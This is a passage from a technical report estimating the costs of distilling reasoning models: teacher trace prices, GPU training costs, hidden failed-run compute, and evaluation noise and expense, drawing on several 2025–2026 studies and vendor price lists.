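| gpt-oss-120B teacher, full traces | 315 million | 13.3 | 86.6% | 924 tokens |

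Shortening the traces cut the GPU-hours per training run by 85% or more, but it barely reduced the total because the teacher had already generated the full traces. With Ministral's shortened traces, producing one student would take 360 GPU-hours from start to finish, compared with 375 for the full traces. That is a 4% saving, for a loss of almost five points of accuracy. Llama's shortened traces preserved more accuracy, but producing them took 67 GPU-hours and saved only about 23 per training run, so it would take three runs to make up the difference.

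The larger saving comes after training. A student trained on Llama's shortened traces gave responses about one eighth as long, which makes it much cheaper to test and use. Someone who plans to run the student millions of times might well accept a three-point loss in accuracy in exchange for the lower running cost.

The loss of accuracy varied by subject. For the three larger students of the Qwen teacher, with all weights updated, it was 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine and 1.4 to 4.0 in science. The researchers think that less can safely be cut from medical traces because they are dense with facts such as drug names and doses. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 67.1% with full traces to 70.2% with Llama's version of the shortened ones. After training on full traces, it often reached the limit of 8,192 tokens before giving an answer.

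Cutting off the end of each trace worked less well than rewriting it for some students. Llama-3.1-8B scored 59.6% with cut traces and 65.2% with Ministral's rewritten ones, though the nine-billion-parameter student did about as well with either. Removing the reasoning altogether was worse still. After that training, the nine-billion-parameter student almost never stopped generating text before the limit, at least when training updated all its weights.

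The last row of the table suggests that choosing a teacher that writes less is a better way to save money. Full traces from gpt-oss-120B, the other teacher, averaged about 1,100 tokens, compared with about 2,500 for the Qwen teacher. Using the shorter traces halved the cost of training the nine-billion-parameter student without lowering its accuracy. In all seven combinations of student and training method compared, gpt-oss-120B's full traces did at least as well as the Qwen teacher's. A teacher that writes less should also be cheaper to run, although the study gives no hours for gpt-oss-120B.

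### When training costs more than the traces

In *Compress-Distill*, the students trained on the data once. For the nine-billion-parameter student, training on one full trace took about a third of a second of GPU time, while generating a correct trace took 4.4 seconds. Training would therefore need 13 passes through the data, in one run or across several, to use as much GPU time as generation. A larger student would need fewer passes.

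In *Reasoning with OmniThought*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba Cloud and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, report training on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 students with five passes through a set of 708,000 problems. They used 64 A800s, a version of Nvidia's older A100 made for the Chinese market.

| Student | Time on 64 GPUs | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Average score on four tests |
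|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 26 hours | 1,664 | $5,000 | 63.4 |
| 32 billion parameters | 140 hours | 8,960 | $26,900 | 77.5 |

The dollar figures are probably too high, because older GPUs usually rent for less than an H100. Even so, training the larger student took about 46 seconds of GPU time per problem, roughly ten times what it took to generate a correct trace in *Compress-Distill*. The comparison is rough, since an A800 is slower than an H100 and these traces may have been longer, but it does show that generation isn't always the larger cost.

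Cai and colleagues give no cost for generating their traces. They collected about two million, some of which came with the public datasets that supplied the problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B generated the rest, and also checked the traces and scored their length and difficulty. If every trace had cost as much as a correct one in *Compress-Distill*, two million would have taken about 2,500 H100-hours, or $7,600.

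Most of those traces were useful mainly as candidates for selection. The smaller student averaged 55.5 when trained on the whole collection and 63.4 when the researchers favoured traces whose difficulty suited its size. The larger student scored 72.8 when trained on the whole collection and 77.5 when trained on a selection that allowed harder traces.

The researchers trained each student at four settings to find the right difficulty, but the GPU-hours in the table are for one run. If the other settings took as long, the search for the larger student used about 36,000 GPU-hours, or up to $108,000 at the same price.

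Small trials are a cheaper way to compare selection methods. The same team trained the smaller student on 10,000 problems in about five hours on eight GPUs, or 40 GPU-hours. With one random trace per problem, it averaged 41.2 on the four tests. Choosing traces by both length and difficulty raised this to 49.6. (The paper's table gives 64.25, but that isn't the average of the four scores beside it.)

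Choosing the data can also be expensive. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Meta built reasoning models with fewer than one billion parameters from scratch. To find out which public datasets were worth including, they trained several models, each leaving out one dataset. They also trained separate models for code, mathematics and general knowledge, and used ten saved versions of each to estimate how much individual examples helped.

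The share of that project's budget spent on choosing data would be a misleading guide for distillation, because the total includes pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. The largest model has 950 million parameters and was pretrained on 4.2 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives about 700 times the computation of the $80 training run in *Compress-Distill*, so even 1% of that pretraining would cost as much as seven such runs.

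### What these accounts leave out

None of these projects reports the cost of labour. The GPU bill for *Compress-Distill* was $2,115, which at $50 an hour would pay for about 42 hours of work, or roughly one person for one week. Designing the study, writing the software and checking 55 student models almost certainly took longer.

The reported figures also omit some computing. The GPU-hours for *Compress-Distill* exclude testing the students and using gpt-oss-120B to compare about 283,000 shortened traces from each of the two models with the originals. That check judged 98% of the shortened traces faithful. Chen and colleagues used a commercial model, GPT-6 Astra, to screen 1,356 proposed types of decision problem for overlap with their tests. It rejected 46%, and the study doesn't report what the screening cost.

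The researchers at Alibaba and Meta also have experience developing language models, so they can often tell which settings are likely to work. A less experienced team might need the same number of GPU-hours for a successful run but more attempts to achieve one, and the hours reported for finished runs don't include those extra attempts.

For a project in a specialised field, the largest omission from these itemised costs is the cost of obtaining questions. *Compress-Distill* and Cai and colleagues both started with large public collections of questions, and every question in *Compress-Distill* came with an answer that software could check.

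Chen and colleagues show how cheaply a model can write questions, but also why that may not be enough. When the teacher model solved its own problems, its most common answer matched the intended answer only 68% of the time. Their stricter filter removed the mismatches, but matching answers can still be wrong.

The GPU time for writing and answering the 16,040 problems cost about $30. Having a human expert check them would take 267 hours at one minute per problem and cost about $13,400 at $50 an hour.

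## Records of failed runs, repeated experiments and evaluation

Most accounts of training costs cover only the runs whose results a team kept. A few teams also disclose how much compute their whole project used. The projects below used 1.5 to 14 times as much compute in total as their final or reported runs did.

### How much computing the final runs leave out

The best record for distillation comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning the reasoning versions on about 2.3 million examples, many of them with traces from QwQ-32B or DeepSeek-R1. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours for the whole project, including failed runs, searches for good settings and tests of different data. Supervised fine-tuning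 took 299,635 GPU-hours, of which the five final runs used 21,293. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $899,000 in total and $64,000 for the final runs.

The ratio for SFT is therefore 14, compared with 3.2 for pretraining and 5.6 for all the training stages together. None of these figures includes generating synthetic data, which took another 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip.

Smaller fine-tuning projects report lower ratios. Twist and colleagues used 40 of their 67 GPU-days for the main experiments, 21 for trying different learning rates and other variations, and only six (9%) for preliminary, debugging and failed runs. Most of the computing beyond the main experiments was therefore deliberate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that classify unsafe prompts, reports a total cost of $88.60 for 109 hours on rented consumer GPUs. The main training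 runs took 45 of those hours.

Three projects that did no distillation help show how wide the range is. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) ran existing models without training them and used roughly 20% of its 600 GPU-hours for the final experiments. *LinMix* (2026) studied how to mix pretraining data, and *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) adapted image models.

| Project | Total GPU-hours | Final or reported runs | Ratio |
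|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, SFT only | 299,635 | 21,293 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3, all training stages | 8,335,040 | 1,485,329 | 5.6 |
| Twist and colleagues | 1,608 | 960 | 1.7 |
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | 109 | 45 | 2.4 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 600 | about 120 | 5 |
| *LinMix* | 51,000 | 34,000 | 1.5 |
| *Who Needs Labels?* | 34,673 | 4,947 | 7.0 |

Most of these ratios compare the total with all the runs in a paper. The totals are much larger relative to a single run, which is what someone pricing a distillation usually has in mind. Each main run by Twist and colleagues took about one GPU-day, and their whole project took about 67 times as much. The total for *LinMix* was 30 times the figure for training one of its largest models.

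The ratio can also be very large when the final run is small. In *Who Needs Labels?*, the final runs on a set of wildlife photographs took 10.7 of 4,160 GPU-hours, a ratio of almost 400. On the dataset with the longest final runs, the ratio was four. Multiplying the cost of a $20 training run by a standard factor is therefore a poor way to estimate a project's total cost. It is better to estimate the number of runs the project will need (*n* in the cost formula) and the size of each.

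### What AI companies spend on experiments

Company accounts also show that final runs take a small share of the computing budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, covers three developers. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

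Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the amount of computation used to train each released model. They divided it by the amount a GPU performs in an hour, assuming that training reaches only part of the chip's top speed, and multiplied the resulting GPU-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, since a company pays for development before the release.

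MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, 22.6% of it on final runs. Zhipu spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6% of about $5 billion. Total spending was therefore between four and ten times the cost of the final runs.

The rest of the money covers synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released, as well as experiments. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models would lower MiniMax's share to 12.2%, about the same as Zhipu's.

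### Whether following a published recipe is cheaper

A company that copies what others have already shown to work should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Zhipu's share doesn't, so Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying has not eliminated the cost of experiments, since both companies still spend much more on them than on final runs.

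But MiniMax and Zhipu build entire models to compete across many subjects. Morrison and colleagues count at least six development cycles in a pipeline like Olmo 3's, each with its own settings and data to choose. Someone who fine-tunes an existing student model on reasoning traces goes through only one.

Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much a settled recipe saves. The team developed its methods on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied them to the 32-billion-parameter model. For SFT, it tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and merged two of the models. All four runs took about 36,900 GPU-hours, which is twice, rather than 14 times, the roughly 18,100 used by the two it kept.

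An outsider would probably do somewhat worse, because the Olmo team already knew its own software and data. But the outsider could still skip a lot of work by reusing collections such as OpenThoughts, which Olmo 3 also reused and which took more than 1,000 experiments to produce.

A recipe helps less when the subject is new. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned open models to reason in Greek. They had commercial models solve existing questions in Greek and kept the traces that reached the known answer, typically 60% to 95% of them. Before training, none of 1,000 traces was in Greek, and afterwards about 98% were in the language of the question. But accuracy didn't improve. The best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5%, compared with 77.2% for the original model.

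Kirouane and Petrocheilos first blamed the training data and built five more sets, none of which helped. Then they trained one version three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights that training adds. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any difference they had seen between datasets. Repeating one run with three seeds at the start would have shown them that they couldn't yet tell a good dataset from a bad one.

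They also calculated how many runs a reliable comparison would need. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of *σ* points and the true difference between two recipes is *Δ* points, then each recipe needs about

**2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ ÷ Δ)²** runs.

The two constants give a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a *σ* of 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs of each recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes 40. Training the nine-billion-parameter student in *Compress-Distill* cost $80 a run. At that price, comparing two recipes would cost $1,760 in the first case and $6,400 in the second.

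Other projects may have much less of this noise. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a variation of 0.3 points over three training runs. Any *σ* based on three runs is a rough estimate.

Someone who only wants a good model can avoid most of this expense by training a few copies and keeping the best. If one run in three really goes badly, as in the Greek project, at least one of three copies would be good 96% of the time. The trainer then needs a test to identify a good copy.

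### Why a 30-question test needs many answers

Reasoning models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model solves different problems each time it is tested. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 16 scores on this test for a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, each with a different random seed. The scores range from 18.3% to 36.7%. A seven-billion-parameter student scored between 41.7% and 65.0%.

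*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds for nine models on small tests. The top of that range is surprisingly high, because with one independent answer to each of 30 questions, the standard deviation can't be more than about 9 points. Something besides ordinary sampling may have contributed.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise. Suppose a student has probability *pᵢ* of solving problem *i*, and *v* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over all the problems. With *N* problems and *k* answers to each, the standard error of the score is

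**√(v ÷ (N × k))**

Quadrupling the number of answers per problem halves the standard deviation of the score. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) measured standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points on AIME 2024 with 16, 32 and 64 answers per problem, which imply 5.6 to 7.2 points with a single answer. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 2.0 points with eight answers, which implies 5.7 with one. Ettinger and colleagues report an average of 0.54 points with 32 answers, which implies 3.1 with one.

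The table below uses 7 points for a single answer, near the top of these estimates. Two students' scores must differ by about 2.8 times the standard error for the gap to be significant at the usual 95% level. That figure is 1.96 × √2, where the √2 accounts for noise in both scores.

The costs assume 18,000 tokens per answer. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), two small reasoning models averaged between 17,000 and 21,500 tokens on competition problems. The prices, $0.40 and $1.56 per million output tokens, are the two used earlier for open models of about 32 billion parameters.

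| Answers per problem | Standard error on these 30 problems | Smallest clear gap between two students | Standard error for similar problems | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 points | 19 points | 9.1 points | $0.20 to $0.80 |
| 8 | 2.5 points | 7 points | 6.4 points | $2 to $7 |
| 32 | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.0 points | $7 to $27 |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 2.4 points | 5.9 points | $14 to $54 |

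When a model answers each problem only once, only a very large improvement is clear. The drop that NovaSky saw after adding coding problems was two questions. If each score came from a single pass through the test, both the drop and the later recovery could easily have been chance.

The fourth column of the table allows for luck in the choice of problems, since the student might have scored higher or lower on another 30. For a student that solves half the problems, the total error with one answer each is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or 9.1 points. Removing the 7 points that come from random answers leaves about 6, because independent errors add as squares. Only adding problems reduces this remaining error, and getting it down to 2 points would take about 270 problems, however many times each one is answered.

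### The price of testing a student

A reasonable set of tests for a student that reasons about mathematics and science might be AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 32 answers per problem, and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with eight answers each. If each GPQA answer takes 7,000 tokens, about what the Qwen teacher in *Compress-Distill* used, all the tests together would take about 46 million tokens and cost between $18 and $71 per student.

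That is about as much as the s1 and *Compress-Distill* training runs cost. The trainer also needs to test the original model and any versions trained with different settings. Testing ten models this way would cost between $180 and $710. A trainer could save money by testing every version with eight answers and using the full set only for the best two or three.

Ettinger and colleagues found that evaluation took 10% to 20% of their computing while they developed the recipe for their seven-billion-parameter model. The share can be much higher for a small distillation, because halving the number of traces halves the computing used in a training run but doesn't shorten the evaluation.

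Reusing another team's score for the original model would be risky, though it would save one round of testing. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, argue that a score depends on the whole setup, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the batch size and the way software splits a model across GPUs can also change results. Testing both models on the same setup costs at most another $71 and removes most of this risk.

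### When experts have to write the test

All these prices are for cases where a suitable test already exists. In a specialised field, the trainer may have to make one, and the questions can easily cost more than all the computing.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos avoided most of that cost by translating English tests. Their Greek benchmark has 5,156 questions, but only 250 are human translations. The rest still needed checking. In one set of 1,319 mathematics problems, an automatic check for numbers changed in translation removed 219. They also found that some scores were too high because test material had leaked into the training data in ways that standard checks missed. Translation only works when someone has already written questions on the subject in another language.

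Suppose a trainer wants 200 usable questions, about as many as GPQA Diamond has. An expert takes two hours to write and answer each question, a second expert spends an hour solving it independently, and a third of the questions turn out to be wrong or ambiguous. The experts would have to write and check 300 questions, which would take 900 hours. These times are assumptions, and hard research questions could take much longer. At $50 an hour, the rate used so far, the test would cost $45,000. At $100 an hour, which may be more realistic for scarce specialists, it would cost $90,000, enough by itself to put the project in the third of Zhang's budget tiers.

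A test of 50 questions would cost a quarter as much, or $11,250 to $22,500. The error from the choice of questions would be about 4.6 points instead of 2.3, if the questions varied in difficulty as much as in the AIME example. That is good enough to detect a large improvement but not to choose between two similar datasets. (Comparing students on the same questions helps, since hard questions tend to lower both scores.)

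Evaluation also costs more when the questions have answers that a script can't mark. If an expert spends five minutes on each answer, marking eight answers to each of 200 questions takes 133 hours, or about $6,700 at $50 an hour, and the trainer pays that again for every model tested. A language model can mark the answers much more cheaply, but Hariri and colleagues note that its marks can be biased towards longer answers or depend on the order in which the answers are presented. An expert would still need to check a sample.

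Many trainers would not pay for any of this. Ettinger and colleagues themselves used informal questions to help choose between versions that had done well on their formal tests. An expert could spend a day questioning the student model for $400, and would probably notice a badly failed run. In the worst of the three Greek runs, for example, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time. But a day of questioning is unlikely to reveal an improvement of three or four points, so a trainer who relies on it could keep buying traces that make no difference.

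## What a trace and a training run cost at current list prices

In December 2026, a 10,000-token reasoning trace costs 40 cents from the most expensive widely available teachers and about two cents from DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that trace costs about half a cent per pass. Whether a project spends more on traces or on training therefore depends largely on the teacher.

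### What teachers charge

Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the companies' top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost the same as Sol until a promotion ended on November 30. Its price then doubled, according to Google Cloud.

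DeepSeek's open-weight models are much cheaper. In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Pro at $1.98 per million output tokens, or twice that at peak times. Peak times total only 35 hours a week, so a trainer who isn't in a hurry can avoid them. The smaller V4.1 Flash costs $0.60 off-peak, according to the vendor Yotta Labs (2026).

Other companies can host an open-weight model and compete on price. Doubleword, which specialises in batch processing, charges $0.18 per million output tokens for the July version of V4 Flash, the predecessor of V4.1 Flash, or $0.09 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. DeepSeek's off-peak price for the same version was $0.66.

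The table gives the price of the output for traces of three lengths, at standard or off-peak rates.

| Teacher | Input, per million | Output, per million | Output if the customer can wait | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 25,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $20 | 20¢ | 40¢ | $1.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $20 | 20¢ | 40¢ | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $10 | 10¢ | 20¢ | 50¢ |
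| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | $10 | 10¢ | 20¢ | 50¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $5 | 5¢ | 10¢ | 25¢ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.66 | $1.98 | none listed | 1¢ | 2¢ | 5¢ |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.60 | none listed | 0.3¢ | 0.6¢ | 1.5¢ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, hosted by Doubleword | $0.09 | $0.18 | $0.09 | 0.09¢ | 0.18¢ | 0.45¢ |

Generating traces suits these discounts because nobody is waiting for each answer. Anthropic takes 50% off requests sent in a batch, and OpenAI has a half-price rate for both GPT-6.2 models. Google advertises the same batch discount on its Gemini API, and the table applies it to Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI also takes 30% off some requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight.

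Closed models can be cheaper than open ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs $0.50 per million output tokens, about a quarter of V4-Pro's price. But Anthropic recommends it for simple, high-volume work such as classification, so it may be a poor teacher for hard problems.

### How long a trace is

The Qwen teacher in *Compress-Distill* averaged about 7,000 tokens on GPQA Diamond, so the 5,000- and 10,000-token columns are reasonable for expert science questions. Two small reasoning models averaged roughly 20,000 tokens on competition mathematics, so the 25,000-token column is reasonable for somewhat harder problems.

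Averages can hide a few very long answers. DeepSeek allows a single response of up to 384,000 tokens, which would cost 76 cents from V4-Pro, about the same as 38 ordinary traces of 10,000 tokens. Capping the length of each response prevents charges this large.

Teachers also differ in how much they write, so the one with the lowest price per token may not have the lowest price per trace. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If Astra solved a problem in 4,000 tokens and Opus 5.5 took 8,000, each trace would cost 16 cents. A trainer could measure the real lengths with a trial of 50 or 100 questions, which would cost a few dollars, or at most about $100 with the most expensive teachers and the longest traces in the table.

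The input usually adds little to the cost of a trace. With Fable 5.2, a 500-token question costs 0.4 cents, or 1% of the price of a 10,000-token trace. But including a 50,000-token document with the question adds 40 cents, which doubles the total. If many questions concern the same document, prompt caching, which lets the provider reuse text it has already processed, reduces that 40 cents to one cent for each question after the first.

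At the 68% yield that the Qwen teacher achieved on GPQA Diamond, a 40-cent trace becomes 59 cents per kept trace.

### Which way prices are moving

The leading American companies have been cutting their prices. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Opus output prices have fallen over several versions. Claude Opus 4.1 costs $75 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Opus 5 at $25. A 10,000-token trace costs 25 cents from Opus 5 and 20 cents from Opus 5.5.

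DeepSeek, by contrast, has raised its prices. It previously sold V4-Pro's output for $0.87 per million tokens, less than half the later off-peak price. The increase matters less than it would for a closed model because V4-Pro's weights are public, so a trainer can look for another host or rent GPUs. The Qwen teacher in *Compress-Distill* cost only about $1.49 per million kept tokens on rented GPUs.

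Anthropic's safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable Opus models, so a trainer who requests traces from Fable 5.2 may get some from Opus instead. Customers with legitimate work in those fields can apply for adjusted safeguards.

### Paying for reasoning that the customer doesn't see

Google Cloud's output price for Gemini 4 covers "response and reasoning", and Anthropic and OpenAI likewise bill for reasoning that they don't show in full. A trainer therefore pays more than the list price for each usable token.

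Suppose a teacher produces *R* tokens of reasoning and *A* tokens of answer, and the customer receives a summary of *S* tokens plus the answer. If the output price is *b* and the summary itself is free, the price per visible token is

**b × (R + A) ÷ (S + A)**

In the example below, each teacher produces 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer. Any summary is 1,000 tokens long. All three lengths are invented.

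| Teacher and what the customer receives | Price of the request | Visible tokens | Price per million visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, summary and answer | 20¢ | 2,000 | $100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, answer only | 20¢ | 1,000 | $200 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, full reasoning and answer | 2¢ | 10,000 | $1.98 |

Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much as V4-Pro per billed token, but 50 to 100 times as much per visible token. The gap would be narrower for easy questions, where the teacher reasons less before answering.

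The price per visible token measures how much text the trainer gets for the money, but not how much a student learns from it. A visible token from one teacher may teach a student more than a visible token from another, because a good summary leaves out repetition and dead ends. *Compress-Distill* found that students could learn a good deal from shortened traces.

Hidden reasoning also makes the bill harder to predict. The customer learns the number of reasoning tokens only after paying for them, and a question that looks simple may use many. The customer also can't check whether the teacher used 9,000 tokens solving the problem or repeating itself.

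### Traces from tasks that use tools

When the teacher uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, cost is best measured per completed task. The teacher may have to run dozens of commands, using each result to choose the next step, and it may fail and have to start again.

In *Evidence Over Plans*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2026) paid for this kind of work on 86 tasks in fields such as software engineering and finance. Each teacher had up to seven attempts at a task in an isolated computing environment and wrote notes for the next attempt after a failure. They used the successful attempts to write instructions for weaker models and didn't train any weights, but an SFT project would need the same kind of record.

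An automatic test gave each attempt a score from 0 to 1, with 1 for complete success. An average of 0.12 therefore means at most 12% of attempts succeeded completely, which gives a minimum cost per success. The researchers estimated the costs for GLM-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex from running times.

| Teacher | Attempts per task | Cost per attempt | Cost per task | Average score | Minimum cost per success |
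|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.00 | $4.11 | $24.72 | 0.120 | $34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.93 | $5.70 | $22.35 | 0.246 | $23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 5.37 | $2.70 | $14.49 | 0.080 | $34 |
| GLM-5 | 3.25 | $3.03 | $9.90 | 0.394 | $10 |

GPT-5.2-Codex was the cheapest per attempt but among the most expensive per success, because so few of its attempts succeeded. GLM-5, an open-weight model from Zhipu, was the cheapest per task and had the highest average score. All 86 tasks together cost between $852 and $2,126, depending on the teacher.

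Much of the expense of such tasks comes from reading the same text over and over. Suppose a teacher makes 30 requests, and each one adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half written by the teacher and half returned by the tools. The first request sends 1,000 tokens of input, the second 2,000, and the last 30,000. Together they send

**1,000 × (30 × 31 ÷ 2) = 465,000 tokens**

At Opus 5.5's prices, the input costs $1.86 and the 15,000 tokens of output cost $0.30. The total is $2.16 for a record of only 30,000 tokens, or $72 per million tokens. Prompt caching reduces the input cost to about $0.24 and the total to $0.54, a saving of three quarters. It barely affects the price of an ordinary trace with a short question.

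Some tasks that use tools are still cheap. In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) had teachers edit spreadsheets and complete household tasks in a text-based game, attempting each task once. The study reports the cost of running the student and how many times cheaper that was than running the teacher. Multiplying the two gives a teacher cost of about three cents per spreadsheet task and 11 cents per game for GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model.

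The most expensive task average in Zhou and colleagues' study is roughly 850 times the spreadsheet figure. The tasks in that study were harder, the teachers were mostly more expensive and there were several attempts. The range is so wide that a general price for "an agentic trace" would be useless, and a trainer would have to run some of the actual tasks to estimate the cost.

### What it costs to train the student

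The cost of SFT depends mainly on the amount of computation. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make the student's prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. So

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs**

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The number of GPU-hours is the number of operations training requires divided by the number a GPU completes in an hour.

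*Compress-Distill* provides a check on this. Its nine-billion-parameter student trained for one epoch on 635 million tokens, which takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. An H100's top speed is about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At that speed the run would have taken 9.6 GPU-hours, but it took 26.7, so the GPUs averaged 36% of their top speed.

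The same student's run on the other teacher's 315 million tokens also works out to 36%. On the smallest dataset, with 24 million tokens, the figure drops to about 26%, perhaps because loading the model and starting the run take a fixed amount of time. The formula therefore underestimates the cost of very small runs.

Other projects support the rest of the formula. When the s1 researchers trained on 59 times as many traces, the run took about 56 times as many GPU-hours. Cai and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student took 5.4 times as long to train as their seven-billion-parameter one, while the formula predicts 4.6 times.

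At 36% of top speed and $3 per GPU-hour, training on a million tokens costs 12.6 cents for a nine-billion-parameter student and 45 cents for a 32-billion-parameter one. Denain and Wu's estimates used rental prices as low as $1.50 an hour, and at that price both figures would halve. A newer GPU lowers the cost only if its speed increases by a larger percentage than its hourly price. A GPU that trains twice as fast but costs $6 an hour would finish sooner for the same money.

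Training for five epochs instead of one multiplies the training cost by five but adds nothing to the cost of the traces. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on one DeepSeek V4-Pro attempt at each of 99 spreadsheet tasks, including the teacher's reasoning. The student's score rose from 28.0% to 55.5% after one epoch and ranged from 61.5% to 72.3% over the next four.

The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the student's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. This avoids most of the work of calculating changes to the original weights and can reduce computation by up to a third.

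### Renting GPUs or paying for a service

Yuan and colleagues ran that training through Tinker, a managed service whose provider operates the GPUs. Someone who instead rents GPUs and installs the training software also pays for any time the GPUs are idle.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains only OpenAI's own models and is closed to new users. Existing users pay $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. At the GPT-4.1 mini price, training on the 635 million tokens in *Compress-Distill* would cost $3,175, about 40 times the $80 that the rented GPUs cost. The customer would not receive the model's weights, and OpenAI plans to withdraw fine-tuned models when it retires their base models.

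Anyone training an open-weight student can compare a service's price per token with the rental cost above. A small project may do well to pay far more than the rental cost if the service saves labour. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on ten million tokens takes about $4.50 of rented GPU time, or 45 cents per million tokens. A service charging ten times as much would cost $45, which is less than the $50 assumed for one hour of labour. At 635 million tokens, the same service would cost about $2,570 more than renting GPUs, enough to pay for 51 hours of work.

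### How the teacher changes the balance

The cost of buying traces and the cost of training on them both rise in proportion to the number and length of the traces. Their ratio is therefore about the same for a small dataset as for a large one. Ignoring input tokens, the ratio is

**trace cost ÷ training cost = (b × h) ÷ (y × e × g)**

Here *b* is the teacher's output price per million tokens, and *h* is the number of billed tokens for each visible one. *y* is the yield, *e* is the number of epochs, and *g* is the cost of training on a million tokens once.

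The table assumes a yield of 80%, three epochs and a GPU price of $3 an hour. The teacher produces 10,000 tokens for each trace. The closed teachers return a fifth of these tokens, as in the example with a summary, so *h* is 5. For the open-weight teachers, *h* is 1.

| Teacher | Cost per kept trace | Ratio for a 32-billion-parameter student | Ratio for a nine-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
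| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 50¢ | 185 | 661 |
| The same models at half price | 25¢ | 93 | 331 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol at half price | 6.3¢ | 23 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | 2.5¢ | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.75¢ | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, hosted by Doubleword, 24-hour batch | 0.11¢ | 0.08 | 0.3 |

With Fable 5.2 or Astra as the teacher, training accounts for less than 1% of the combined cost of traces and training. This is partly because these teachers return only short summaries of their reasoning, which are cheap to train on. If they returned all their reasoning, the ratio of trace cost to training cost for the larger student would fall from 185 to 37, mostly because training would cost five times as much.

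With the cheapest open-weight teachers, training the larger student costs more than buying the traces, so a trainer has little reason to economise on traces and could afford to buy several for each question and keep the best. With an expensive closed teacher, finding good questions before buying any traces saves much more than finding cheaper GPUs.

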